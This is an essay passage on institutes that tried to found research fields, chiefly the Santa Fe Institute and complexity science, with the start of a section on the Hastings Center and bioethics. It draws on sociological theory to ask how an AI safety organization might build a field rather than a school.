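# Research institutes that set out to found new fields, and what they show for AI safety

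## What counts as founding a field

Most research institutes work in an existing science, but a few have set out to create a research area that universities did not yet teach and no funding agency had a budget for. In 1969 Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center to study the moral questions that new medicine was raising. In 1984 a group of senior physicists set up the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico to build a general science of complexity, the study of systems such as cities, ecosystems and markets whose behaviour emerges from many interacting parts.

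The Santa Fe Institute and the Hastings Center both had money and good connections. Santa Fe's founders included Nobel laureates, and the Rockefeller Foundation backed the Hastings Center. American medical schools now require bioethics, and nearly every American hospital has an ethics committee or its equivalent, according to the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser (2017) quotes at length in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Complexity research still has its name and admirers, but only six of the 115 complexity scientists Li Vigni interviewed in *Complexity sciences* still endorsed the project of a discipline. He calls complexity a "scientific platform", a meeting place where specialties share tools and a label while their members stay in their home disciplines. So a field grew up around the Hastings Center, while something closer to a school, though an unusually open one, grew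 up around Santa Fe. Money and prominent backers can't explain the difference.

A dedicated institute is an organization with its own budget, leadership and mission that exists for one area of research, such as a university's cancer centre with its own director. If it belongs to no university, company or government, it is also a standalone institute. A marine research station owned by a private trust would be one example. A field is a research area with its own problems, training, venues and jobs, and it would continue if its founding institute closed. Seismology is a field. If any single earthquake laboratory closed, universities would still train seismologists and insurers would still employ them.

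A school is a group with shared ideas and methods that recruits, publishes and is cited mainly within its own circle. For example, a group of psychotherapists might train one another in their founder's technique and read mostly one another's books. They may be right and may help many patients, but if their clinic closed, few outsiders would carry on the work.

The last term is the cross-cutting problem, which needs several specialties and so falls outside the remit of every team and funding category. For example, a town may flood because of farm drainage upstream, a badly placed bridge and a late warning. The hydrologist, the engineer and the forecaster can each show that most of the causes lie outside their own specialty.

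AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and some of its organizations exist to take on cross-cutting problems that no existing team owns. Such an organization has to decide whether to do the work itself or to develop people elsewhere who will continue it, because the two aims call for different hiring and spending. People in AI safety have asked about field-building for over a decade. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Muehlhauser (2014) asked a sociologist how such movements form. For his 2017 case studies, written at the funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser chose histories partly because they resembled the young field of research on AI risk. More recently, Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he thinks a well-funded organization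 could become the rallying point for principled research on alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what they ought to pursue) while keeping a restrictive intellectual environment. Such an organization would have founded a school of thought rather than a field, even with enough money for a field.

### Fields as movements

Scott Frickel, the sociologist in MIRI's interview, had worked out a general answer with his colleague Neil Gross. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) uses ideas from research on social movements to explain how disciplines, subfields and theory groups arise. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as an organized effort to change what a research community studies, or how, against resistance from others in that community. The movement's core members consciously pursue a more or less coherent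 programme. The movement is political in the modest sense that its success would move attention, posts and money from some people to others. It lasts for a limited time, so its disappearance is not by itself a sign of failure.

Frickel and Gross define a movement partly by the resistance it meets. If nobody objects to a new idea, researchers take it up and there is no movement to explain. This limits where the theory applies, because a cross-cutting problem may suffer more from neglect than from opposition. Frickel and Gross do allow for movements that raise under-discussed topics, but neglect turns into resistance only once somebody asks for a share of the academic posts.

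Their theory has four propositions. Law and economics, the use of economic analysis to study legal rules, is a good running example because hardly anyone disputes that it succeeded. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and was entering the mainstream of American legal scholarship by the 1980s. Muehlhauser takes its history from Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008).

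**Complaints by high-status researchers.** A movement is more likely to emerge when eminent people object to the main intellectual tendencies of the day. The fullest readily available account of the reasoning is second-hand, in *R5* (2023), a reader's public notes on the article. Breaking with the mainstream puts a career at risk, and few people would take that risk only in the hope of advancement, so they need a real grievance. Older researchers with secure posts have the least to lose by acting on one. The notes give the example of Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the dominant sociologist Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. Newcomers can also bring grievances. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog essay on social explanation, mentions the women and African American scholars who entered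 urban studies in the 1960s and found that the received views did not fit their own experience.

Several movements started by obscure researchers without senior patrons would be evidence against this proposition. Bioethics is partial evidence, since many of its early full-time scholars were theologians and philosophers with no standing in medicine, though some had standing in their own disciplines. The proposition is only about whether a movement starts, so the Santa Fe Institute fits it very well regardless of what happened to complexity research afterwards. It had eminent scientists who objected to narrow specialization.

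**Access to resources.** Movements are more likely to succeed when they have access to research money, jobs, prestige and places to publish. Members still have to teach, win grants and earn a living, so a line of work without jobs or places to publish will lose even people who like it. Jobs did become available in law and economics. The John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, much of it for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had such programmes, other schools felt pressure to keep up.

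The proposition that resources bring success would be doubtful if rich movements failed about as often as poor ones. Complexity looks like a rich movement that failed, since the European Commission put more than 100 million euros into projects under that label between 2004 and 2015, yet dedicated PhD programmes stayed rare. But a defender can reply that complexity lacked a different resource, jobs. Jobs are among the resources that are supposed to bring success, but they are also a large part of what "institutional stability" means. Unless somebody measures the resources before the outcome is known, the proposition is close to true by definition. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross also hold that a tight job market helps movements by breeding dissent. If plenty and shortage can both help, it is even harder to say which history would refute their theory.

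The third condition is that a movement's members have places where they can have sustained contact with people who might join, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments. Frickel and Gross call these places micromobilization contexts. Graduate programmes matter most, because that is where new researchers choose their subjects. Henry Manne, the legal scholar who organized much of law and economics, seems to have understood this well. He ran seminars of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and a similar programme for judges that 40% of the federal bench had attended by 1990. His Olin fellowships paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows took academic posts, mostly in law schools.

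A field that spread through publications or an instrument while its members hardly met would fit this proposition poorly, as would a movement with busy summer schools whose students all went back to other work. The proposition also puts standalone institutes at a disadvantage, because they usually have no degree students of their own and must rely on students from universities.

**Framing that suits the audience.** A movement's success also depends on whether its members frame their ideas to address the concerns of the people they want to win over. Frickel and Gross think that researchers want their work to fit their image of themselves as intellectuals. A biologist who thinks of herself as a careful experimenter will be slow to join a movement that looks speculative, however good its arguments. Members therefore work to develop a shared identity, an origin story and an account of how they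 differ from rivals.

Cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later, looks like a case of bad framing. Its early advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of cryobiologists, the scientists whose help they most needed. According to one cryonicist, the cryobiologists responded by changing their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser thinks this may have stunted the field, but he is very unsure and says doubts about revival might fully explain its slow growth.

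Law and economics suggests that a new field can succeed without tact. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles saying that everyone in it was completely wrong. Baird said they would reply that they were only 80 percent wrong. Posner may have fared better than the cryonicists because he wrote for lawyers, in articles they could answer, while the cryonicists went to the newspapers. But it is too easy to find explanations like this for any movement once its outcome is known.

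Understanding Society makes a related objection to the whole theory, that "general theory" is too grand a name. The theory gives conditions under which movements do better, and sketches why, but it does not trace how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser in the interview that, as a practical recipe, the theory was still under development. He also warned that case studies are designed to give rich detail about a single instance, not generalizable knowledge, and he wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines, countries and kinds of academic institution. Testing most of the propositions would also require comparisons. The first three say that something is "more likely", other things being equal, and a single history can neither confirm nor refute a claim about likelihood.

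### Five signs of a field

Frickel and Gross explain success but don't say how to recognize it. For that, Li Vigni draws on sociologists and historians who treat a discipline as a means to professional autonomy. In their view, a discipline exists when somebody needs a certified competence for a task and rewards it with a job title, a salary and a budget. They look at training (degrees, courses and PhD programmes), professional venues (societies, journals, conferences and departments) and social support (from the state, industry or the public), though they differ in which of these they stress. Training is especially important because a discipline lasts only if it replaces the people who leave.

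A field can be smaller than a discipline, so the tests need some adjustment. Social support covers two things that are worth separating, the people who pay for research and the people who pay to use it. There should also be a check that the area doesn't hang on one institute. Finally, many accounts of disciplines include a body of shared knowledge, which a count of degrees and journals would miss. That gives five signs:

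1. Several independent funders and research groups support the area. If one foundation pays for everything, a change of mind on its board can end the work.
2. Training produces new researchers. A summer school helps, but a PhD programme commits a university for years.
3. Journals, conferences or societies exist in which strangers judge one another's work.
4. Outside users pay for the expertise, as insurers pay for seismology.
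5. Researchers broadly agree on the main problems. They may disagree fiercely about the answers.

The last is the hardest to observe, though co-authorship records offer a partial measure. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) traced who wrote papers with whom in nine areas, from cosmic strings to nanotechnology. They found that the number of co-authorship links $E$ grows with the number of authors $N$ roughly as $E \propto N^{\alpha}$. In all nine areas $\alpha$ was above 1, which means that the average number of links per author rose as the area grew. At some point in each area, the scattered clusters of co-authors joined into one component that held most of them. This happened at about 61 authors in research on prions, 228 in cosmic strings and 6,285 in sustainability science. Cold fusion was the exception in the pair's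 earlier work, with an exponent consistent with 1, at which links per author stay flat. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the same transition across many fields, broad and narrow, using over 189,000 articles.

Bettencourt and Kaiser take the transition as a signal that researchers now share questions, concepts and methods. That seems reasonable, and policymakers could compute it easily, but it is less useful for telling a field from a school. A dozen people who all write papers together form a single connected component from the start, and a closed circle would pass this test more easily than an open one. Agreement is a weak test for the same reason, since a school usually has more of it than a field.

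An area can also show some of these signs without the others, and most often it has venues but no jobs. A founder can start a journal with a small grant and some willing editors, but jobs exist only if individual universities or employers decide to hire. Science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other, is an example. In an interview published by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the researcher Sørensen recalled that his first meeting of the main society drew about 100 people, and that recent ones draw between 2,000 and 3,000. He also saw substantial growth in centres and departments. Yet Li Vigni describes the area as having few departments and degrees, and says its students find work on the strength of their training in sociology, anthropology or history. Both can be right, since the number of departments can grow substantially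 and still be small. But a field's survival depends more on whether employers hire people for their training in it than on how many people attend its meetings.

Funding can also be a misleading sign of a new field. A European Commission official told Li Vigni that calls for research on complex systems drew applicants who claimed to use ideas from the area but did not. Several grants under one label therefore do not show that several research groups share a subject. Of the five signs, paying users and training deserve the most weight, because no founder can produce either alone.

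### Cause and timing

An area may show all five signs and still owe little to its institute. People tend to found institutes where interest is already growing, and donors tend to fund work that already looks promising, so a field that follows an institute might have formed without it.

The Hastings Center and the Santa Fe Institute both have this problem. Scientists, theologians and philosophers were discussing the ethics of new medicine at conferences throughout the 1960s, before the Hastings Center opened. Some complexity research centres were older than the Santa Fe Institute, as were nearly all of the methods its members used. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early philanthropists, but he adds that it is hard to know for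 sure. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* explains how fields such as DNA nanotechnology became established, but describes its explanations as speculative.

A funder's good judgement also makes it harder to tell whether the funder helped found a field. FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* describes how Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation put almost all of his money into an area that had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938. The essay credits courage and trust, and suggests that AI's philanthropists could afford similar bets. But a funder with good judgement picks researchers who would have done well with somebody else's money, and from a distance this looks much like causing their success. Weaver had little to show in the early years, which is some evidence that he did more than back work that was already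 succeeding.

A new tool may also give rise to both the institute and the field. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and concluded that each began with a new method or tool, as high-energy physics did with particle detectors. He rejects the idea that more funding, large teams or specific theories explain them all. If he is right, an institute matters mostly when it builds a tool or arrives just after one. Law and economics fits this explanation about as well as it fits Frickel and Gross's. Economic analysis was a tool that lawyers had barely used, and Baird remembered that great work was easy at the time. He said he got tenure for pointing out in bankruptcy law that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. But Krauss studied fields that exist, so his sample leaves out tools that founded no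 field, and it can't show whether a new tool would have been enough without jobs, students and meeting places.

Better evidence has to come from the details of each case, such as dates, which show what existed before the institute opened. Frickel and Gross included failed attempts among their examples because a condition that failures and successes share cannot explain the difference between them. The most direct evidence follows individual people from an institute into posts that it does not control. Manne's 16 fellows out of 33 are evidence of this kind. They tie the outcome to the programme more closely than dates do, though whoever chose the fellows presumably looked for students who would have had good careers anyway.

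## The Santa Fe Institute and complexity science

The Santa Fe Institute grew out of a weekly discussion among senior scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, started the discussions in 1982. He was also advising the White House, and had noticed that its staff cared much less about science than about politics. Cowan thought that physicists had been wrong to avoid "soft" subjects and should take the first step towards studying human affairs. David Pines, a physicist who joined in early 1983, soon brought in Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate from Caltech. German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own account of its early years, relies on Cowan's memoirs and Pines's memories.

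The founders complained mainly that nobody funded work between disciplines. A physicist and a biologist who wanted to collaborate had to apply for money as one or the other, and government agencies wouldn't support a new institute without a track record. The founders had this complaint before they had picked a problem to study. According to Li Vigni, a sociologist who studied the institute's archives, they agreed on using computers to bring disciplines together and on almost nothing else. Some wanted to study artificial intelligence, while others preferred cognition or living things, and they differed even over how big the institute should be. They settled on complex systems only after several discussions.

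In May 1984 the founders incorporated as the Rio Grande Institute, because a local treatment centre for alcoholics already had the name they wanted. (Cowan later bought the name for $5,000.) That autumn they invited leading scientists to two workshops and asked what interested them. "We were picking the people, not the topics", Cowan wrote. About 90 percent of those invited accepted.

The institute had chosen to study complex systems, which are easier to illustrate than to define. Bowles, in *Friedrich Hayek’s Economy of Knowledge*, quotes the definition of Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. A complex system has many parts, which interact in such a way that someone who knew all about the parts and their interactions would still find it hard to work out what the whole will do. In a variant of a standard textbook example, there are 100 shareholders. One sells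 whatever happens, another sells once one person has sold, a third once two people have sold, and so on, until all 100 have sold. If the shareholder who was waiting for one sale waits for two instead, the first person sells and nobody follows. This change prevents a crash, though it hardly alters the average shareholder.

Anyone can work through this case on paper, but with thousands of shareholders who also learn from each other, the practical method is to simulate each one on a computer. Researchers call such a program an agent-based model, and it became one of the institute's favourite tools.

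### Prestige, visitors and workshops

The founders first planned a graduate university without departments. Gell-Mann wanted an endowment of $300 million. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, Li Vigni (2025) found a $230 million plan in the archives, with $80 million for forty professorial chairs and $60 million to hire a hundred scientists. The institute's budget in 1985 was $83,000. Most gifts were between one and five thousand dollars, and many came from board members.

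The founders had useful contacts. Cowan knew the head of research at the US Department of Energy from the White House Science Council, who arranged $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, was harder to persuade. Its head, Erich Bloch, spent a day in Santa Fe in 1986 without committing himself. At dinner that evening, Jack Campbell, a former governor of New Mexico, asked him how an agency could support anything new if its experts only funded research they already knew. Bloch matched the Department of Energy's money. Cowan openly acknowledged in the institute's bulletin that a list of Nobel winners and members of the National Academy had made the idea of complexity look more respectable.

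Half a million dollars a year could pay for meetings but not for forty professorships, so the institute kept very few residents and relied on external faculty. An external professor has a salaried university post, holds a formal position at Santa Fe for years, and usually visits for a few weeks a year. The Simons Institute in Berkeley also relies on visitors with posts elsewhere.

The visitors met in what the institute called integrative workshops, which brought together two or three dozen people for one to two weeks. Each person gave a talk, and then the group looked for connections between the talks. The founders also hoped to form standing research networks on subjects such as theoretical immunology and protein structure, but none worked out. Pines said they had only their own personal networks.

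From 1988 the institute also ran summer schools, and more than a thousand students had attended by 2010. The schools taught a particular view of which things count as complex systems, which tools to use on them (agent-based models, network theory, statistical physics) and which problems to begin with (financial markets, immune systems, cities). Li Vigni visited a dozen complexity institutes in Europe and the United States and met doctoral students and postdocs who had attended one of the summer schools.

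This model made the institute easy to join. A physicist could spend two weeks on economics and still come up for promotion in physics, so even eminent people had little to lose by taking part. But the model created hardly any jobs. By 1991, when Ed Knapp became president, the founders knew they could not afford a graduate university, which would have trained its own doctoral students. The institute therefore provided excellent meeting places, which Frickel and Gross thought movements need, but the people who met there had almost nowhere to make a career.

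### The economics programme

The economics programme is the best example of the model working as the founders hoped. In 1986 John Reed, chief executive of the bank Citicorp, wanted to know why his economists had not foreseen its heavy losses in Latin America. He ran into Robert McCormick Adams, director of the Smithsonian Institution and a supporter of the new institute, who suggested that Santa Fe might help. Cowan invited Reed and a few of his staff, and after a day discussing financial markets, Reed agreed to pay for a workshop.

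In 1987, the physicist Philip Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow, both Nobel laureates, led a two-week meeting of ten economists and ten scientists from the institute. Reed then committed $1 million over four years to a continuing programme, and Arrow's Stanford colleague W. Brian Arthur came to run it. Arthur later became the institute's first resident fellow.

Neoclassical economists usually assume that people are well informed and that their choices reach an equilibrium. The Santa Fe group wanted to study markets without these assumptions. In an agent-based model, simulated traders can follow crude rules and react to each other, and the market may never reach equilibrium. The computer scientist John Holland contributed genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate rules by keeping the ones that do well and making new variants of them. A simulated trader can use such an algorithm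 to revise its trading rules based on their past results.

The programme still exists, nearly forty years after a chance meeting between two men. The Santa Fe Institute has launched a fourth volume of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System*. One of its chapters, Arthur's *Combinatorial Evolution*, describes how new things arise from combinations of older ones. It is harder to judge how far the programme's ideas have spread. German calls complexity economics an often-cited remedy for the failings of traditional theory, but Bowles, an economist at the institute, writes that economists rarely use the term "complexity". Reed was paying to find out whether Citicorp's forecasts would improve, and German doesn't say whether they did.

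Still, the episode shows what the institute could offer that a university department could not. Reed had a practical question that his own specialists had failed to answer, and within about a year ten economists and ten outsiders were meeting to discuss it. The meeting did not require any department to give up a post, but for the same reason it did not leave any department with a new post in complexity economics.

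### Why there are no laboratories

The Santa Fe Institute has offices, blackboards and computers but no laboratories, and most of the institutes that imitate it have none either. Complexity scientists often attribute this to their subject, since the equations for complex systems are usually too hard to solve by hand. Li Vigni doubts this explanation because almost anything is a complex system by the usual definition, and biologists and sociologists had long studied such systems with microscopes and interviews. He also found that the founders had wanted laboratories. They wrote them into the articles of incorporation, and Gell-Mann said that experiments would set Santa Fe apart from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had none.

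Money was one reason the institute never got an experimental programme. Daniel Stein, a physicist who was a postdoc there in the 1980s, recalled that such a programme would have cost far more than the founders could raise. Computers cost much less, and as late as 2013 the institute replaced its entire computing cluster for $50,000.

In 1993 the institute was trying to buy a mansion in the hills outside Santa Fe, in a residential area with many retired professionals. Some residents wrote to the local press about traffic and the loss of green space, and wondered who would get the building if the institute went bankrupt. Others suspected that the institute was a government think tank that would keep expanding. The institute's vice-president assured the city that its researchers experimented only on whiteboards and computers. The institute also promised that student "pollution" would be minor.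 The city allowed the purchase but banned laboratories and student dormitories on the site.

Li Vigni gives much weight to this dispute, which nobody had written about before, but it probably only confirmed an outcome that lack of money had already determined. By then the institute had gone nine years without a laboratory, and even the $230 million plan set aside only $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms together. Li Vigni suggests that with the full sum, complexity science might have used more kinds of evidence and involved other disciplines. That is possible, but the founders, who would have chosen most of the hundred scientists, were physicists and chemists, several of them with long experience of simulation at Los Alamos.

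Physicists' habits also mattered. Of 26 students and researchers whose backgrounds the institute's bulletin listed in 2001, 19 came from physics, computer science or mathematics. Researchers from other fields sometimes felt that the physicists had come to teach them their own subject. After a workshop on the prehistory of the American Southwest, the archaeologist George Gumerman raised this in a letter to Gell-Mann, which the institute printed in its bulletin. He worried about the assumption that archaeologists would get better at archaeology by learning about complexity from the institute's experts, and he asked whether those experts were interested in what archaeologists meant by "complexity".

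The institute was cheap to copy because it had no laboratories, and a new centre needed little more than office space. But its members had to get their data from other people, and critics soon said they were working without data.

### The search for a general theory

Until the mid-1990s the institute's main scientific ambition was a general theory of complex adaptive systems, whose parts change their behaviour as they learn or evolve. If markets, immune systems and ecosystems obeyed the same laws, anyone who understood those laws could teach something to researchers in all three fields. A general theory would also have given complexity science a problem of its own.

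In June 1995 the journalist John Horgan attacked the project in a *Scientific American* article, "From Complexity to Perplexity". He wrote that the institute had done very well at public relations and that even some of its own scientists were worried about the gap between rhetoric and results. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had been involved since the founding workshops, told him that there had been tremendous hype. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had twice spent a week at the institute. He called artificial life, the attempt to find the principles of living things through computer simulation, "basically a fact-free science". He said that on his last visit he was the only person to mention a fact, and that the others thought it in rather bad taste.

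The article had a large effect for a piece of journalism. According to Li Vigni, the trustees and scientific advisers excluded some people and officially gave up the search for a general theory. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president in 1996, pressed for closer work with experimenters, and the institute's next call for postdocs favoured applicants who would collect data elsewhere. The article probably didn't cause all this alone. Horgan's most damaging quotations came from people who knew the institute well, so he may have made public a doubt that was already common there. The trustees also had to consider donors.

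After 1995 the institute's members looked for what Li Vigni calls local but transversal theories, which explain one phenomenon wherever it occurs. GlobeNewswire's *New study identifies shared mathematical principle linking how cells, companies, and cities* (2026) describes a recent example, a paper on how the number of different functions in a system grows with the system's size. A company's functions are its kinds of job, and a bacterium's are its kinds of protein. The paper starts from Heaps' law, a rule from linguistics that the number of different words $D$ in a text of $N$ words grows roughly as $D \propto N^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a company that grew fourfold would have only twice as many kinds of job. In cells, companies, universities and American federal agencies, the variety of functions did grow more slowly than size. Cities did not fit this pattern,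 because variety grew faster with population in smaller cities and slowed only as cities became larger.

This work is more modest and easier to test than the general theory, and it uses a lot of facts, so Horgan's criticism would not apply to it. But giving up the general theory made it harder to found a discipline, because established fields already covered most of the remaining problems. Biologists already study animal metabolism and epidemiologists study contagion, and a student who wants to work on either can take a degree in biology or public health.

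### Sixty institutes

The number of complexity institutes kept growing after the general theory had gone. Li Vigni took his figures from an approximate list by the physicist and entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. There were a couple of such institutes in 1980, more than ten in 1994, twenty in 2001, forty in 2005 and sixty in 2010. After that the number levelled off, and by 2021 he thought it was probably falling, since some centres had closed. The Santa Fe Institute took credit for the spread and remarked in its bulletin that imitation is the sincerest form of flattery. After his own visits, Li Vigni thought this too simple. He sorted the institutes into six types:

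- centres that are older than Santa Fe and later took on some of its features
- faithful copies, which keep to its version of the subject and raise money mainly from private donors
- centres in its tradition that live mainly on public money, and that drop some of its approaches and add new ones
- centres that it inspired but where theorists work alongside practitioners
- centres that use the label because it can hold a mixed team together
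- public centres with roots in statistical and condensed matter physics, where many researchers ignore Santa Fe and a few despise it

The Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden belongs to the last group. Its researchers use "complexity" in a sense that physicists had adopted by the 1970s. Li Vigni doesn't give a number for each type, so his work doesn't show what share of the sixty would exist without Santa Fe. Some of them have clear links to it. Ricard Solé, who founded the Barcelona Complex Systems Lab, has been an external professor at Santa Fe since 1997, and Michel Morvan held the same position while he directed the complexity institute in Lyon.

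Paul Bourgine, an engineer who had followed the Santa Fe Institute from its early days, tried to set up a French equivalent in Paris in the 1990s and failed. The Parisian Complex Systems Institute began in 2003, with Bourgine as its director. The American example was available both times, so something else must have changed. Li Vigni thinks the boom of the early 2000s was very likely due to the success of network theory, the study of how the pattern of links in a system affects what happens in it. Guillaume Beslon, a former director of the Lyon institute, credited cheap computing. Both explanations are consistent with Krauss's view that new fields come from new tools.

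European funding arrived at about the same time. The European Commission spent more than 100 million euros between 2004 and 2015, according to an informed but unaudited estimate. It comes from a British mathematician who had evaluated such projects and e-mailed the figure to Li Vigni. The Commission funded only temporary projects. When its priorities changed, universities had no permanent complexity posts to maintain, and dedicated PhD programmes were still rare.

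### A discipline or a platform

Li Vigni bases his judgement of complexity science on unusually extensive evidence for the history of a single institute. For his doctorate he did 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States. Of those people, 115 were complexity scientists, and the rest included staff, journalists, policymakers and theorists of complexity from other traditions. He also visited about a dozen laboratories and used the institute's archives and the 40 issues of its bulletin. Five of the six interviewees who still believed in a discipline of complexity were what he calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who raise money and set up institutions for complexity as such.

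He chose most of his interviewees around two institutes, Santa Fe and Paris, so they are not a random sample of people who work on complex systems. But one would most expect to find believers there, which makes the figure of six more striking. Most of the interviews he quotes took place at least twenty years after Horgan's article, and the founders would have answered differently in 1985.

What people told him about their careers is as useful as the count. A French geographer said he didn't feel more like a complexity scientist than a geographer. Doctoral students and postdocs at complexity institutes said they had come for a technique or to work with a particular researcher, never to study complexity. A German biophysicist remembered a project whose members kept "complexity" out of the title because they thought the term was oversold. Young researchers who spent time at a complexity institute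 could have trouble finding a permanent job, since a physics department might doubt that work on societies contained enough physics.

Li Vigni concluded that the institute had failed to make complexity a discipline. He attributed the label's continued wide use to complexity's role as a scientific platform. Its members tend to have minority views or methods in their home disciplines. They apply for grants together, then return to those disciplines in a stronger position. The vague definition of a complex system helps because it excludes nobody. A biologist can apply the term to a cell and a geographer can apply it to a city, and they can still share workshops and software.

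Li Vigni is a critic of the institute as well as its historian. *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* argues that the institute's idea of complex adaptive systems promotes a Darwinian and capitalist view of the economy, and that its fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity. Readers may reasonably discount some of his adjectives, but his evidence on degrees and jobs, such as his count of PhD programmes, doesn't depend on his opinion of the institute.

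The founders' recollections suggest a more lenient standard for judging the institute. Pines told German that they had not been disillusioned with universities, but thought universities were bad at nurturing new fields and that an institute could help such fields grow. If that was the aim, the institute could succeed without complexity science becoming a discipline, by helping several specialties that later became established elsewhere.

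In the 2000s, a few physicists who knew about networks founded computational epidemiology, which simulates how diseases spread through populations. Public health officials were reluctant at first to treat them as colleagues, but the physicists' forecasts turned out well, they spent time with the officials, and some of them are now accepted members of the profession. Agent-based models have spread even more widely. Christopher Langton, who worked at Santa Fe, developed SWARM, an open-source platform for them. People have used it and a similar program from MIT for purposes as different as agricultural planning, school science lessons and military studies. Network specialists now hold central positions in physics and computer science.

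How much of this the Santa Fe Institute caused is unclear. Langton's version of agent-based modelling was the only one of the main tools that did not already exist. The institute's members adapted the others and taught them to people who would not otherwise have learned them. That contribution is real but difficult to measure, and a defender of the platform can always find a successful specialty whose members once attended a workshop. Testing the claim would require following the summer-school students and comparing them with similar people who did not attend. Li Vigni's interviews come closest to such a study, but he didn't design them for that purpose.

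Pines's standard also seems to be partly hindsight. In 1984 the founders wanted a university with its own doctorates, and the institute pursued a general science of complexity for about ten years. It failed at both. But it did fairly well at moving methods between disciplines, on a small budget and without having to persuade anyone to give up a department. So whether a platform is a failure depends on the problem. A platform suits a problem that people in existing disciplines can keep working on once they have the right tools, but not one that needs someone to work on it full time for a whole career, because its visitors have other jobs to return to.

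### The five signs in 2026

Complexity science is strongest in its journals and conferences. The *Program* of the 2026 Conference on Complex Systems lists events from 9 to 16 October, starting with warm-up days for young researchers that include a talk on how to communicate across disciplines. The journal *Frontiers in Complex Systems* has sections for networks, theory and cross-disciplinary work. The Santa Fe Institute deserves only part of the credit for such venues. It never put much effort into a scientific society, whereas a society was one of the main things that held the European researchers together.

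The area also has several independent funders and groups, though Santa Fe's own funding has become more private. In 1988, when the institute's budget first passed $1 million, its two federal funders may have paid for close to half of it. In 2024 it spent $17.0 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*. About 5 percent of that, $803,341, was federal money, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632*, a copy of the federal audit record. Contributions made up 91 percent of its $51.8 million in revenue that year.

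The institute does not depend on a single patron, since *Soup to nuts* (Vittitow, 2013) mentioned more than 300 donors, but its income is uneven. *Santa Fe Institute*, NonprofitScan's unofficial digest of tax filings, lists revenue of $57.8 million in 2021 and $9.2 million in 2023. At the end of 2024 the institute had net assets of $84.4 million, which is comfortable for its size but less than a third of what Gell-Mann had hoped for, even before adjusting for inflation.

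Complexity scientists agree less about their field's main problems than the shared name suggests. The institute has published a collection of "foundational papers" with commentaries by leading complexity scientists. petterhol.me's *salon des refuses foundational papers of complexity* (2024), a network scientist's blog post, argues that many of these papers did not start any line of research that led to today's complexity science, and lists five omissions. Scientists in well-established fields also argue over who came first, but complexity scientists disagree even about which research belongs to their subject. Physicists who work on complex systems tend to study phase transitions, biologists self-organization, and geographers the paths by which cities develop, and no single problem would rank near the top for all of them.

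Outside users pay for some of the work. Citicorp did, and governments now seek out some of the specialties labeled complexity science. But these users want an epidemiologist who can simulate an outbreak or an economist who understands crashes, and they can hire one without knowing that complexity science exists. No profession has formed that certifies people in complexity science.

The Santa Fe Institute trains researchers through a summer school and postdoctoral fellowships. The next summer school runs from 8 June to 1 July 2027, according to the institute's *Complex Systems Summer School* page. The institute has 21 postdocs, 10 resident faculty, more than 100 external faculty and about 1,000 visitors a year, according to *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*, its call for 2027 fellows. Fellows stay for up to three years. One former fellow, Vicky Chuqiao Yang, who helped to lead the study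 of cells and companies, is now an assistant professor at MIT's business school. In 2021, Li Vigni found that master's degrees in complex systems were somewhat more common than PhD programmes, and there may be more of both now.

The fellowship is open to applicants with a PhD in any scientific discipline. The institute can be this open because departments elsewhere train its recruits and usually employ them afterwards. If it closed, network scientists and epidemiologists would keep their jobs and go on using the tools of complexity science. Universities would have little reason to replace the institute, since few of them have students who need a teacher of complexity science.

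## The Hastings Center, the Kennedy Institute and bioethics

Few employers wanted a complexity scientist as such, but hospitals and medical schools came to want bioethicists, although neither had shown much interest in outside advice on ethics during the 1960s. Doctors then had jurisdiction over medical ethics, the recognized right to decide what was ethical in medicine. Muehlhauser describes a pragmatic approach in which a good doctor was one who competently did what was best for the patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) had a code of ethics, but from 1903 it left the interpretation to individual doctors. The code contained standards by which "a physician may determine the propriety of his conduct".

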